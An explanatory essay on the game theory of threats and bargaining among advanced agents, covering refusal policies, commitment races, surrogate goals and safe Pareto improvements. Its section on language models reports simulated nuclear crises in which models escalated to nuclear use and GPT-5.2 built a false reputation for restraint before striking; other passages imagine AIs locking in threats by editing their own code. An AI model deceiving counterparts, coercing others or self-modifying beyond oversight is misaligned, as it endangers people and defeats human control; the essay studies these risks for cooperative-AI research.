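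Fiona's reasoning seems strange because she would refuse while holding the letter, by imagining a world in which it never came. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* reaches the same conclusion about a similar case, in which the best policy is to refuse even after seeing that the blackmailer has released a computer virus. If the blackmailer's predictions are never wrong, the real Fiona can't receive a letter. Only the Fiona in the prediction could, and her refusal keeps the blackmailer from sending the real one.

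But if the blackmailer's predictions are sometimes wrong, Fiona will sometimes get a letter and lose $1,000,000. If the predictions are right with probability x, Carl expects to lose $1,000x and Fiona $1,000,000(1 − x). At 99 per cent accuracy, Carl loses $990 on average and Fiona loses $10,000. Fiona does better only if the blackmailer is right more than about 99.9 per cent of the time.

More generally, if the threatener demands D and threatens a harm of H, refusing is the better policy when

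x > H/(H + D).

In the threat game, where the demand D is 4 and the harm H is 10, refusing is the better policy only if the threatener predicts the agent's response correctly more than 71 per cent of the time. The hardest threats to refuse are small demands backed by enormous harm. If a superintelligence demanded a single asteroid and threatened to destroy a civilisation, the civilisation would need to be almost certain that the superintelligence could predict a refusal before refusing made sense. An agent that chooses between policies in this way would therefore refuse some threats and give in to others.

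### When does refusal pay?

An agent may also be threatened for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. Suppose a share a of the agents it meets would threaten it if they knew that it always paid, and a share m would threaten it even if they knew that it always refused. If they all carry out their threats, a payer loses an average of 4a per meeting and a refuser loses 10m. Refusing is better only when

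10m < 4a, that is, when m < 0.4a.

Suppose half of all agents would threaten an agent known to pay. Refusing is then better if fewer than a fifth would threaten an agent known to refuse. If a tenth would threaten the refuser, it loses an average of 1, while the payer loses an average of 2. If three tenths would, the refuser loses an average of 3, so paying is better.

Refusing is a better policy if some threateners are bluffing. If only half of them attack after a refusal, m can be as high as 0.8a before refusing becomes worse than giving in. Refusing is also better if threateners return to threaten a payer again, since giving in three times is worse than being attacked once. In that case, refusing is better even if every agent that would threaten a payer would also threaten a refuser.

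### Who would threaten a known refuser?

In the threat game, a threatener that can't tell refusers from payers will threaten everyone if more than a fifth of them pay. A lone refuser therefore gets as many threats as the payers do, and loses 10 each time instead of 4. If so many agents refuse that fewer than a fifth pay, the threats stop for everyone, including those who would have paid. Refusing is then a public good, like punishing defectors, and each agent would rather leave it to the others.

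An agent may also have committed itself to attacking before it knew that refusers existed. Readers on LessWrong compared such an agent to a boulder rolling towards a driver. A sensible driver swerves for a boulder, but this gives other agents a reason to turn themselves into boulders. Mikhail Samin, who has defended a version of refusal on the forum, replied that a driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for anything that became a boulder in order to make drivers swerve. This removes the incentive if the driver can tell the two kinds of boulder apart. That might be difficult for a superintelligence facing a swarm of hostile probes, which could be a tool of extortion or machines still running after their makers died.

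Another reader pointed out that the target and the threatener are in the same position. Each wants to commit regardless of what the other does, the target so that threatening it is pointless and the threatener so that refusing is pointless. Knowing that both are rational doesn't tell us which will succeed. The target needs some other advantage, such as an ability to cooperate with other targets, and the reader thought the threatener might have advantages too.

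Refusing can't deter an agent that wants to do the harm anyway. If a bank says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage, it is giving what Schelling would call a warning, and an owner who ignores it on principle will lose the house. A threatener might also attack to improve its reputation. *Factors of extortion scenarios* says that carrying out a threat can make others fear the threatener and make its later threats more credible, but that the overall effect on its reputation will probably be bad in most cases. In the threat game, the threatener loses only 1 by attacking, so it would gain from attacking a refuser if the benefit to its reputation were worth more than 1.

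### Giving in some of the time

Yudkowsky developed a middle course, partly in online fiction, and Samin later applied it to threats. The agent gives in at random, with a probability just low enough that the other side gains nothing by making the demand.

The simplest case is the ultimatum game. One agent, the proposer, suggests how to divide 100 units, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose 50 each is fair and the proposer demands 60. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 60p, which is less than the fair 50 when p is less than 5/6.

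If the responder accepts 83 per cent of the time, the proposer expects 49.8, slightly less than it would get from a fair offer. The responder expects 33.2, and the two together lose an average of 17. Always rejecting would leave both with nothing, while always accepting would give the responder 40 this time, but a proposer that knew the responder would always accept would have no reason to offer even 40.

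The next table gives the results for larger demands when the responder accepts as often as it can without letting the proposer gain. In practice, the responder would accept slightly less often.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| **70** | 71% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| **80** | 63% | 50 | 13 | 38 |
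| **90** | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

Samin also applies the rule to a game of chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and a crash gives both drivers −100. The fair outcome is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth an average of 2 to each driver, so swerving while the other goes straight must be worth −1. If one driver commits to going straight, the other should swerve 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver expects about −4, which is poor but much better than the −100 from a certain crash.

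The rule works less well in the threat game, where threatening the target becomes profitable if it complies more than a fifth of the time. If it complies exactly a fifth of the time, the target loses an average of 8.8 per threat, compared with 10 if it always refuses. Giving in at random is much better than always refusing only if the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out its threat. If the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, Samin advises it never to give in.

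### What if the other side expected a different policy?

Samin concludes that sophisticated agents would have little reason to threaten one another, because a threat would gain them slightly less than a fair deal. He doesn't think it matters whether the other side commits first, because an agent can respond to a demand in the same way whenever it learns of it. If an agent does commit to an unfair demand, in many games the responder will still accept it most of the time.

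Anthony DiGiovanni, who studied conditional disclosure with Clifton, objects that this argument assumes the threatener knew the responder's policy when it committed. Threatening an agent known to follow Samin's rule may be irrational, but a threatener might have already committed to its threat with good reason to expect a different policy.

A small doubt is enough to cause this problem. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a chance q that the responder accepts any demand for 60, and otherwise expects it to accept 83 per cent of the time. By committing to the demand, the proposer expects

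60q + 49.8(1 − q),

which is more than 50 if q is above about 2 per cent. If the second kind of responder accepted only 80 per cent of the time, the proposer would commit only if q was above 17 per cent. If that kind always refused, q would have to be above 83 per cent. The responder can therefore deter more of the agents that are unsure of its policy by refusing more often, but it then wastes more whenever one of them makes the demand anyway.

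This makes Samin's argument most convincing for agents that can read each other's policies before they commit. Two superintelligences a thousand light years apart would have to guess each other's policies, and DiGiovanni doubts that even advanced AIs will reliably agree on which deal is fair.

### Whose idea of fairness?

Samin's rule doesn't require two agents to agree on what is fair. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A thinks 50 each is fair while B thinks it deserves 60. If B demands 60, A accepts just under five sixths of the time, so B expects just under 50 and A about 33. If A proposes an equal split, B thinks A deserves only 40 and accepts just under four fifths of the time, so each expects about 40. They lose about a sixth or a fifth of the total on average, but they reach a deal most of the time.

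B might try to gain by adopting a more selfish standard. If B claims to deserve 80 and A gives way, A gets 20. If A insists on equal shares instead, B will accept just under 40 per cent of the time, which leaves each with almost 20 on average. Insisting therefore loses A almost nothing, while it reduces B's share from 80 to almost 20. Samin likewise advises against moving towards an unequal standard just because the other side keeps rejecting fair offers.

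The standard of fairness should not reward threats. Suppose two agents can produce 100 together and nothing apart, and the first can give up 10 to make the second lose 40. A common way to divide the total is to start from what each agent would have if talks failed, then share the improvement equally. If the first agent threatens to do the harm when talks fail, the starting point is −10 for itself and −40 for the other. A deal then improves the total by 150, so each gains 75, and the first agent gets 65 and the second 35, instead of 50 each.

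A threat-resistant bargaining solution is designed to remove this advantage. Samin mentions one called the ROSE value as a possible standard of fairness. In the example, such a solution does not count harm that the first agent would do only to improve its bargaining position. Both agents then start from zero, and each gets 50.

Leaving out such harm doesn't help against an agent that would benefit from it. If the first agent gained 10 from the harm instead of losing 10, it really would cause the harm if talks failed. The starting point would then be 10 and −40, and the first agent would get 75 while the second got 25. This agent is in the same position as the raider in the last section.

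### Refusal can protect an invader

A policy of ignoring every threat also makes an agent impossible to deter. If such an agent invades a star system, the defender does better to give up the system without a fight, because fighting would only add to its losses. So agents that want to seize their neighbours' property have as much reason to adopt the policy as agents that want to keep their own.

Samin accepts a similar consequence for criminal law. He thinks the threat of punishment wouldn't work on smarter people, though it would still make sense to lock up criminals to prevent further crimes. A reader objected that a state has an interest in punishing one offender to discourage the rest, whatever that offender's policy is.

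The rule of giving in at random can restore some deterrence if the defender treats the invasion itself as an unfair demand. The invader gains 4 if the defender does nothing and loses 6 if the defender attacks, so it expects to lose by invading if the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. But this doesn't deter an agent that ignores every threat, because it won't consider that chance when it decides whether to invade. An agent that wants to resist blackmail without endangering its neighbours therefore has to distinguish demands to respect what others own from demands for more than the demander's fair share. To do so, it needs a prior rule about who is entitled to what, which is also needed to distinguish deterrence from blackmail.

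A punisher has no influence over refusers because it relies on a threat, but a universal policy of conditional cooperation could still work among them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a conditional cooperator does better by defecting against a defector than by cooperating, so saying that it will defect is only a warning. A refuser can therefore cooperate with it without giving in to a threat.

### How language models handle threats

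In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. They then announced an intended action and at the same time chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident.

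None of the models ever chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The most accommodating action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all actions. Yet refusing to concede didn't stop the threats. At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. Payne found that threats led to further escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

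The models often failed to predict each other when it mattered most. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, sometimes by striking after its opponents had learned to expect restraint. In one, it spent 18 turns building a reputation for doing less than it announced. On the next and last turn, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident then turned into all-out war.

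An agent that refuses every threat relies on others to predict its behaviour from what they can see. These models couldn't read each other's code or bind themselves to a policy, and they predicted mostly from past moves. Claude did what it announced 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once the conflict turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

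It is hard to know how far these results apply outside the game, because there were only 21 games, every one ended with a clear winner, and the models were often told in the scenarios that backing down would be disastrous. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all the games in English and tests whether models are more restrained in other languages. Still, the games suggest that two sides that refuse to back down can do each other enormous harm if neither expects the other to refuse.

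Developers can also tell a model how to respond to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), a paper on redirecting threats towards something harmless, includes instructions for a model to always give in to highly effective threats and to ignore those that are empty, silly or too small. For example, a manufacturer should ignore a protester who threatens to stop watering his own houseplants unless the company ends a product line. A restaurant owner should not hand over $10,000 to save one meal from a rude customer.

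These instructions should stop a model from giving in to threats that could hardly hurt it. But if a model always gives in to severe and credible threats in the threat game, anyone who knows its instructions has a reason to make their threats severe and credible.

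## What happens when two agents commit to incompatible demands?

One agent may commit to refusing every threat, and another to carrying out every threat it makes. If they meet, neither can back down, even if each commitment was sensible given what the agent knew at the time. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that some agents have a reason to make such commitments as early as they can.

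Kokotajlo describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a strong enough reason to protect their reputation. Suppose two such agents, A and B, are dividing 100 units, and both get nothing if they disagree. If B learns that A has bound itself to take 90, B does best to accept 10. Each agent therefore gains by binding itself first. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race.

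### What it means to commit first

For Kokotajlo, which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Suppose A is a billion years older than B but has never settled on a policy. A simulates B, discovers that B will fight unless it gets 90, and concludes that it should accept 10. B wins even though it committed much later, because it committed without learning about A. In Alexander's story, the younger machine simulates the older one in order to negotiate. By Kokotajlo's reasoning, it should have committed before running the simulation.

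An agent can also learn too much just by thinking. If A works out what a clever opponent would demand, A may face the same pressure to give way as if it had seen the demand. So A has a reason to commit before thinking very hard.

Racing to commit first makes the commitments worse, because an agent that commits early knows less about the world, game theory and the agents it will meet. Kokotajlo accepts that agents would weigh this against the advantage of going first, but he thinks the race would still make them commit much too soon. They would all gain if everyone learned more beforehand, yet each gains by committing earlier than the others. An AI that will one day be far wiser than humans might therefore bind itself while it is still naive. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He imagines how badly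 this could have gone if she had been able to make the threat binding.

One objection is that humans rarely carry out threats or fight destructive wars. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its own code, could more easily convince others that it had done so, and might be harder to retaliate against.

### Two definitions of bullying

Two agents can end up at war even if neither wants to exploit anyone. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about commitment races and then bind themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and neither can avoid an all-out war.

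The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are rules for sharing the gains from a deal, measured from what each agent would get if talks failed. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, the Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes each agent's gain proportional to the most it could gain.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 star systems and get nothing if they disagree. A can use all of them, but B can use at most 50.

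- **Nash:** each gets 50, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest possible product. A 60–40 split, for example, gives 2,400.
- **Kalai-Smorodinsky:** A could gain at most 100 and B at most 50, so A should get twice as much as B. A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

If B could use all 100 systems, both rules would give 50 each. B's limit removes only deals that give B more than 50, which neither rule would have chosen. The Nash solution assumes that removing unchosen options should make no difference. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops that assumption and gives A a larger share because A could gain more than B. Both positions are reasonable.

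If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, A claims 66.7 systems and B claims 50, a total of 116.7, which is more than the 100 available. Each sees the other as a bully and punishes it. If they had swapped rules, A would have claimed 50 and B 33.3, leaving 16.7 systems unclaimed.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in agents trained by machine learning. In one of their games, two players each choose between two options and get nothing if they choose differently. One option gives 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and the second gives them 2 each. An agent that wants the largest total prefers the first option, while an agent that cares about equality prefers the second. Agents trained separately cooperated fairly well if they had the same standard of fairness and much worse if they had different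 ones. In another game, agents sometimes mistook the other agent's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

The researchers then built agents that could switch to another standard when they noticed a disagreement. Two of these agents failed to cooperate only when they had no acceptable standard in common. But when a flexible agent met an inflexible one, it followed the inflexible agent's standard, which gives each agent a reason to be inflexible.

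### A race in numbers

Two agents that agree on what is fair can still make incompatible demands if each tries to get more than its fair share. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and each can either commit to demanding 60 or wait, without seeing what the other does.

| | B locks in | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **A waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Each agent wants to lock in if the other waits, and to wait if the other locks in. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one of them locks in, but the agents have no way to settle which one it will be. If they are in the same position and choose separately, they are more likely to play the symmetric equilibrium, in which both lock in with the same probability p. Locking in and waiting must then be equally good:

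60(1 − p) = 40p + 50(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2.

Both agents lock in 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 48 instead of the 50 it would get if both always waited. Over 50 independent meetings, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

Larger demands lead to more conflict:

| Demand | Chance that each agent locks in | Chance of conflict | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
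| **60** | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| **70** | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| **80** | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| **90** | 80% | 64% | 18 |

These figures assume that agents make a new choice at each meeting, but an agent with a universal policy treats everyone the same way. Suppose a fifth of agents always lock in a demand for 60 and the rest always wait. The average payoff is still 48, but only the agents that lock in ever fight. An agent that locks in can expect to fight 10 of the next 50 agents it meets, and has about a one in 70,000 chance of fighting none of them. If a single war could destroy it, this risk matters far more than its average payoff.

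Agents are also more careful when conflict would be disastrous. If a conflict gave each side −950 instead of 0, each would lock in only 1 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one conflict in 50 meetings would be about 0.5 per cent. If the agents knew they would always make the same choice because they reason alike, both would wait.

Agents may fight more often if they can demand everything. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) analyses negotiators who can bind themselves for a small fee. If every attempt to commit succeeds, three outcomes are possible: one side takes everything, the other side does, or there is a high probability of conflict. If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, the only possible outcome is that both sides try to commit to the whole amount and end up in conflict with probability q². Attempts that succeed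 90 per cent of the time therefore lead to conflict 81 per cent of the time. Waiting is unattractive because an agent that waits gets almost nothing if the other's attempt succeeds, and misses the chance to take everything if that attempt fails.

People playing for small amounts of money do much better than this. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), 288 people played the ultimatum game with 12 euros over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. When both players could make irrevocable commitments at the same time before bargaining, standard theory predicted that the responder would demand 10 euros. Most people instead demanded about half, and by the later rounds they wasted almost nothing. They chose 6 each even though the proposer kept 2 euros if talks failed, so splitting the gains equally would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. Half is an obvious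 compromise when dividing money, but superintelligences with very different needs might not have an obvious compromise.

There is little direct evidence about AI agents. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) observes that much of the research on negotiating agents uses offers that don't bind anyone until the other side accepts.

### Would superintelligences avoid the race?

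Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo on LessWrong that commitment races happen only between agents that act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed. He argues that his rule of giving in at random works no matter how early the other side commits. He expects the right version of this reasoning to cover every case, but he can't derive it from first principles.

Kokotajlo agrees that an agent worth calling rational would probably cope with such conflicts, but he worries that developers might build a different kind of agent. Under the standard theories of rational choice, an agent should respond to whatever incentives it faces. An AI might follow one of these theories by design or learn to do so early in training, and by the time it was clever enough to choose a better theory, it might already have committed itself. Even so, he expects AIs to manage these conflicts better than humans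 do. He points out that most people would pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure it has a solution even in theory. He thinks everyone may simply race as cleverly as they can, with some trading and cooperation along the way. He also doubts that AIs will be better than humans at this if they learn it from humans or defer to them.

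Martín Soto, who has researched updateless choice, objects that an opponent could exploit Yudkowsky's method by adopting a policy of punishing anyone who follows it, more heavily the further their idea of fairness is from the opponent's. This would give Yudkowsky a reason to change what he considers fair. Yudkowsky answers that he would refuse to deal with such an opponent on its terms, so it would gain nothing. Soto replies that Yudkowsky would lose out too, and that a young superintelligence might expect others to give way to it.

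### Updateless agents and their starting beliefs

An updateless agent can keep a promise that has become unattractive, but Soto argued in 2024 that updateless choice only moves the problem of incompatible demands into the agent's starting beliefs.

For example, in the 60–60 game, an agent does better to lock in if it thinks the other is less than 20 per cent likely to do so. Suppose A and B both initially put the chance at 10 per cent. Each expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting, so both adopt a policy of locking in, regardless of what they later learn. When they meet, each discovers that the other has locked in too. An agent that was free to reconsider would now accept 40, but an updateless agent keeps to its policy, so both get nothing.

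An agent can avoid incompatible commitments by letting its choice depend on what it learns about the other agent, but the other can exploit this by committing to an unfair demand. Ignoring that information makes the agent harder to exploit but makes incompatible commitments more likely. The agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned.

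Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says that what the past self would have wanted depends on its beliefs about other agents. If two updateless agents start with different beliefs, their policies may be incompatible. He gives a probability below 50 per cent that superintelligences will easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races.

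Greater intelligence may not help much either. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat an equally improved copy of itself. Superintelligences would be better than humans at finding ways to cooperate, but also at finding ways to get slightly more than their share.

### Delaying commitments

One remedy is to give agents time to change their minds. Under a protocol called Boomerang, agents publish their commitments on a shared system that records the order of the commitments. Each commitment becomes binding after a fixed delay, and the agent can cancel it until then.

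Suppose A and B both lock in 60, with A one second ahead of B, and the delay is one minute:

1. Before its minute is up, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or cancel its demand.
2. B committed later, so it may make its decision depend on A's. A may not make its decision depend on B's.
3. B submits "cancel if A keeps its demand", and A submits "keep".
4. After the deadlines, the agents open their decisions. A gets 60 and B gets 40.

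The decisions are sealed because otherwise A could immediately announce that it would never cancel, which would start a new race. Anyone who learns of a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, a rule meant to discourage leaks.

This replaces a war with an unequal deal, and the delay gives agents time to notice that their commitments clash or that another deal would suit both better. But B can still refuse to cancel, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also get around the sealing rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted proxy to submit it. The biggest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system, since an agent that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't need it. Superintelligences a thousand light years apart would also need a delay of at least a thousand years to hear about each other's commitments before they became binding.

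Economists have studied less formal ways for commitments to end. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) assumes that commitments lapse at random. The negotiators begin with incompatible demands and agree when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal if commitments lapse more quickly. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) lets negotiators back down at a cost, and finds that those familiar with each other agree immediately. Superintelligences meeting for the first time would not have that familiarity. They might also be reluctant to make commitments that lapse, because these would protect them less against threats.

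### Revising a commitment after learning something new

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a remedy for agents that commit before they have thought of every possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what it should have believed at the start had it known about that possibility, and then follows the policy that would have looked best given those beliefs.

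In one example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who moves first and can predict her perfectly. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She plans to go straight whatever happens, because she expects the other driver to foresee this and swerve. She hasn't considered that some drivers are crazy and never swerve.

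If the other driver goes straight, Alice realises that he may be crazy. Suppose she decides she should have assigned this a probability of c from the start. Always going straight would then have been worth −10c on average. Being willing to swerve would have been worth −1, because even a sane driver would have predicted it and gone straight. So she should swerve if c is more than one tenth.

A sane driver can exploit this by going straight, so that Alice worries he is crazy and gets out of his way. She could prevent this by ignoring any discovery that would make her exploitable, but she would then crash into the drivers who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid both problems, and they prefer an agent that is sometimes exploitable. They leave open when an agent would want to make itself closed-minded instead, which it might if others could predict a fixed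 policy more easily.

This remedy would help an AI that had committed to the Nash solution without knowing that other reasonable standards existed, but it would not help A and B in the 60–60 game if they had already considered every possibility and were too optimistic about each other.

### Committing without looking at the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (LessWrong, April 2025) argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent has to commit before it simulates the other side, but it can delay the simulation indefinitely. While neither has simulated the other, neither can intimidate the other, so both can think carefully and aim for a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

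The post also proposes a way to keep small disagreements from becoming disasters. Suppose each agent demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 per cent, because 49 − ½(51 − 47) = 47. The extra punishment discourages reckless demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent, hoping to meet one that wanted only 30, and would still get 49 if it was wrong.

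The post's author soon doubted the argument. On 13 April, he put the chance that it worked at 75 per cent, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to demand. Three days later, he reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to anyone who had locked in an unfair demand without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some conflicts and, by the post's own reasoning, would not encourage unfair demands, since the agents making them couldn't have known about the exception. But if many agents added it, locking in an unfair demand without looking would benefit an agent after all, and the race would start again.

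He still thought that milder punishment might limit the damage when demands overlap slightly. In the 60–60 game, his rule would leave each agent with 20 instead of nothing after a collision. But if agents know this, they have less reason to wait. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent now locks in its demand a third of the time, conflicts rise from 4 to 11 per cent of meetings, and the average payoff falls from 48 to 46.7. Making conflict less destructive can leave both sides worse off unless something keeps them from becoming more aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks the most promising safeguards are safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

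## Can the harm from failed threats be reduced without agreeing on what is fair?

Suppose countries A and B are about to fight over a territory worth 1 to each of them. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, so A expects 0.6 and B expects 0.2. If they instead held a lottery that gave A a 70 per cent chance of getting the territory, A would expect 0.7 and B 0.3. The countries would have to agree on the odds, but not on who deserves the territory. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a lottery like this to illustrate safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022.

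The lottery is safe only if it replaces a war that would have happened anyway. Suppose A and B would have avoided war with a deal that gave A 0.78 and B 0.22. If B knows it can have the lottery instead, it will refuse the deal, and A will be worse off. So the agents have to make the same demands and concessions as they would without the lottery, and change only what happens when their demands are incompatible.

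In symbols, let G be the original game, G′ the changed game, and Π(G) whatever outcome the agents would reach in G. Then G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on G if, for every agent i,

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)),

where uᵢ is the value of an outcome to agent i. This must be true however the agents might play, given some assumptions about how they treat similar games, and at least one agent must do strictly better in at least one possible case. Nobody has to predict Π(G).

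Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) make two such assumptions in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. The first is that agents never choose a dominated action, so removing one doesn't change how they play. The second is that agents play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their actions match up one to one and each agent's payoffs differ only in scale and starting point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. A payoff of v in one game then becomes mv + b in the other, where m is positive and each agent can have its own m and b.

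### Surrogate goals

In 2017, Tobias Baumann described one way to use this idea against threats. Suppose the target in the threat game is a civilisation that has handed its decisions to an AI agent. An attack lowers the threatener's payoff by 1 and the target's by 10. The civilisation gives the agent a surrogate goal of stopping the threatener from burning one unit of the threatener's own resources. The agent must mind this burning exactly as much as an attack, although the civilisation doesn't mind it at all. The threatener can now threaten to burn the unit instead of threatening to attack.

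| | Threatener's payoff | Payoff as the agent sees it | Civilisation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives in to either threat** | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| **Agent refuses, threatener attacks** | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| **Agent refuses, threatener burns resources** | −1 | −10 | 0 |

If the agent gives in with probability c and the threatener always carries out a failed threat, the threatener expects to gain 4c − (1 − c), or 5c − 1, whether it threatens to attack or to burn resources. It therefore has no reason to prefer either threat. If c is 0.3, the threatener expects to gain 0.5 from either, but the civilisation expects to lose 8.2 from a threat to attack and only 1.2 from a threat to burn resources.

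The agent has to give in to both threats equally often. If it gave in to threats to burn resources only 25 per cent of the time, the threatener would expect to gain 0.25 from making one and would go back to threatening an attack. Giving in to them too often would attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made. For example, an agent that gives in to 15 per cent of threats to attack isn't worth threatening, because the threatener would expect to lose 0.25, but it would become worth threatening if it gave in to 25 per cent of threats to burn resources.

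The surrogate goal also has to be credible, because the civilisation has a reason to fake it. Once the threatener has threatened to burn its own resources, the civilisation would like its agent to refuse, since the civilisation loses 4 if the agent gives in and nothing if the agent refuses. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent would ignore such a threat. It then expects the agent to give in 27 per cent of the time instead of 30, which lowers its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.35, so it threatens an attack instead.

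Even a threatener that fully trusts the surrogate goal is only indifferent between threatening an attack and threatening to burn resources, so it might still threaten an attack. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* suggests making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of attack. If it gave in to 29 per cent of them, the threatener would expect 0.45 from threatening an attack and 0.5 from threatening to burn resources. The drawback is that a threatener that hadn't noticed the surrogate goal would be refused slightly more often, and would attack when refused.

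A surrogate goal leaves the threatener just as well off as before, whereas a policy of refusing every threat takes something away from it. The civilisation also doesn't need to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered the threatener a fixed payment for peace. But a surrogate goal can't deflect a raider that profits from its raids, because burning resources would give the raider nothing.

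### Promises that others can check afterwards

To trust a surrogate goal, a threatener needs to know a lot about how the agent makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises others can check by watching what the agents do.

In their main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and both want the unclaimed part. Each can send its navy or announce a diplomatic claim.

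| | B announces | B sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **A announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **A sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's established waters. Neither would do this by default, because claiming everything while the other claimed only the disputed part would provoke international outrage. But if both claimed everything and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. This total of 7 is the highest possible, so if each country expects to get nearly 5 by default, no single outcome can give both what they expect.

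They can still gain by playing what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each country writes "navy" or "announce" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their papers at the same time. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular lottery for each combination of words. If A writes "navy" and B writes "announce", for example, there is a two-thirds chance that A gets 8 and B gets −1, and a one-third chance of the reverse. On average, A gets 5 and B gets 2.

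| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes "announce"** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **A writes "navy"** | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff v has become 0.6v + 2, so the games are isomorphic and no payoff has fallen. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last cell, but their formula gives −4.) When both countries write "navy", they can produce the −4 payoff by tossing a coin to choose between joint control and war. If they promised to skip the war altogether, writing "navy" would become more attractive and they might play differently.

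Anyone can check whether the countries obeyed the lottery, especially if they draw it with public random numbers, so a court or the countries' concern for their reputations could enforce the promise. Two superintelligences might have no court and no reputation at stake, so the one that drew −1 could ignore the result and send its fleet. The other would know at once that it had been cheated, but knowing this might not help it.

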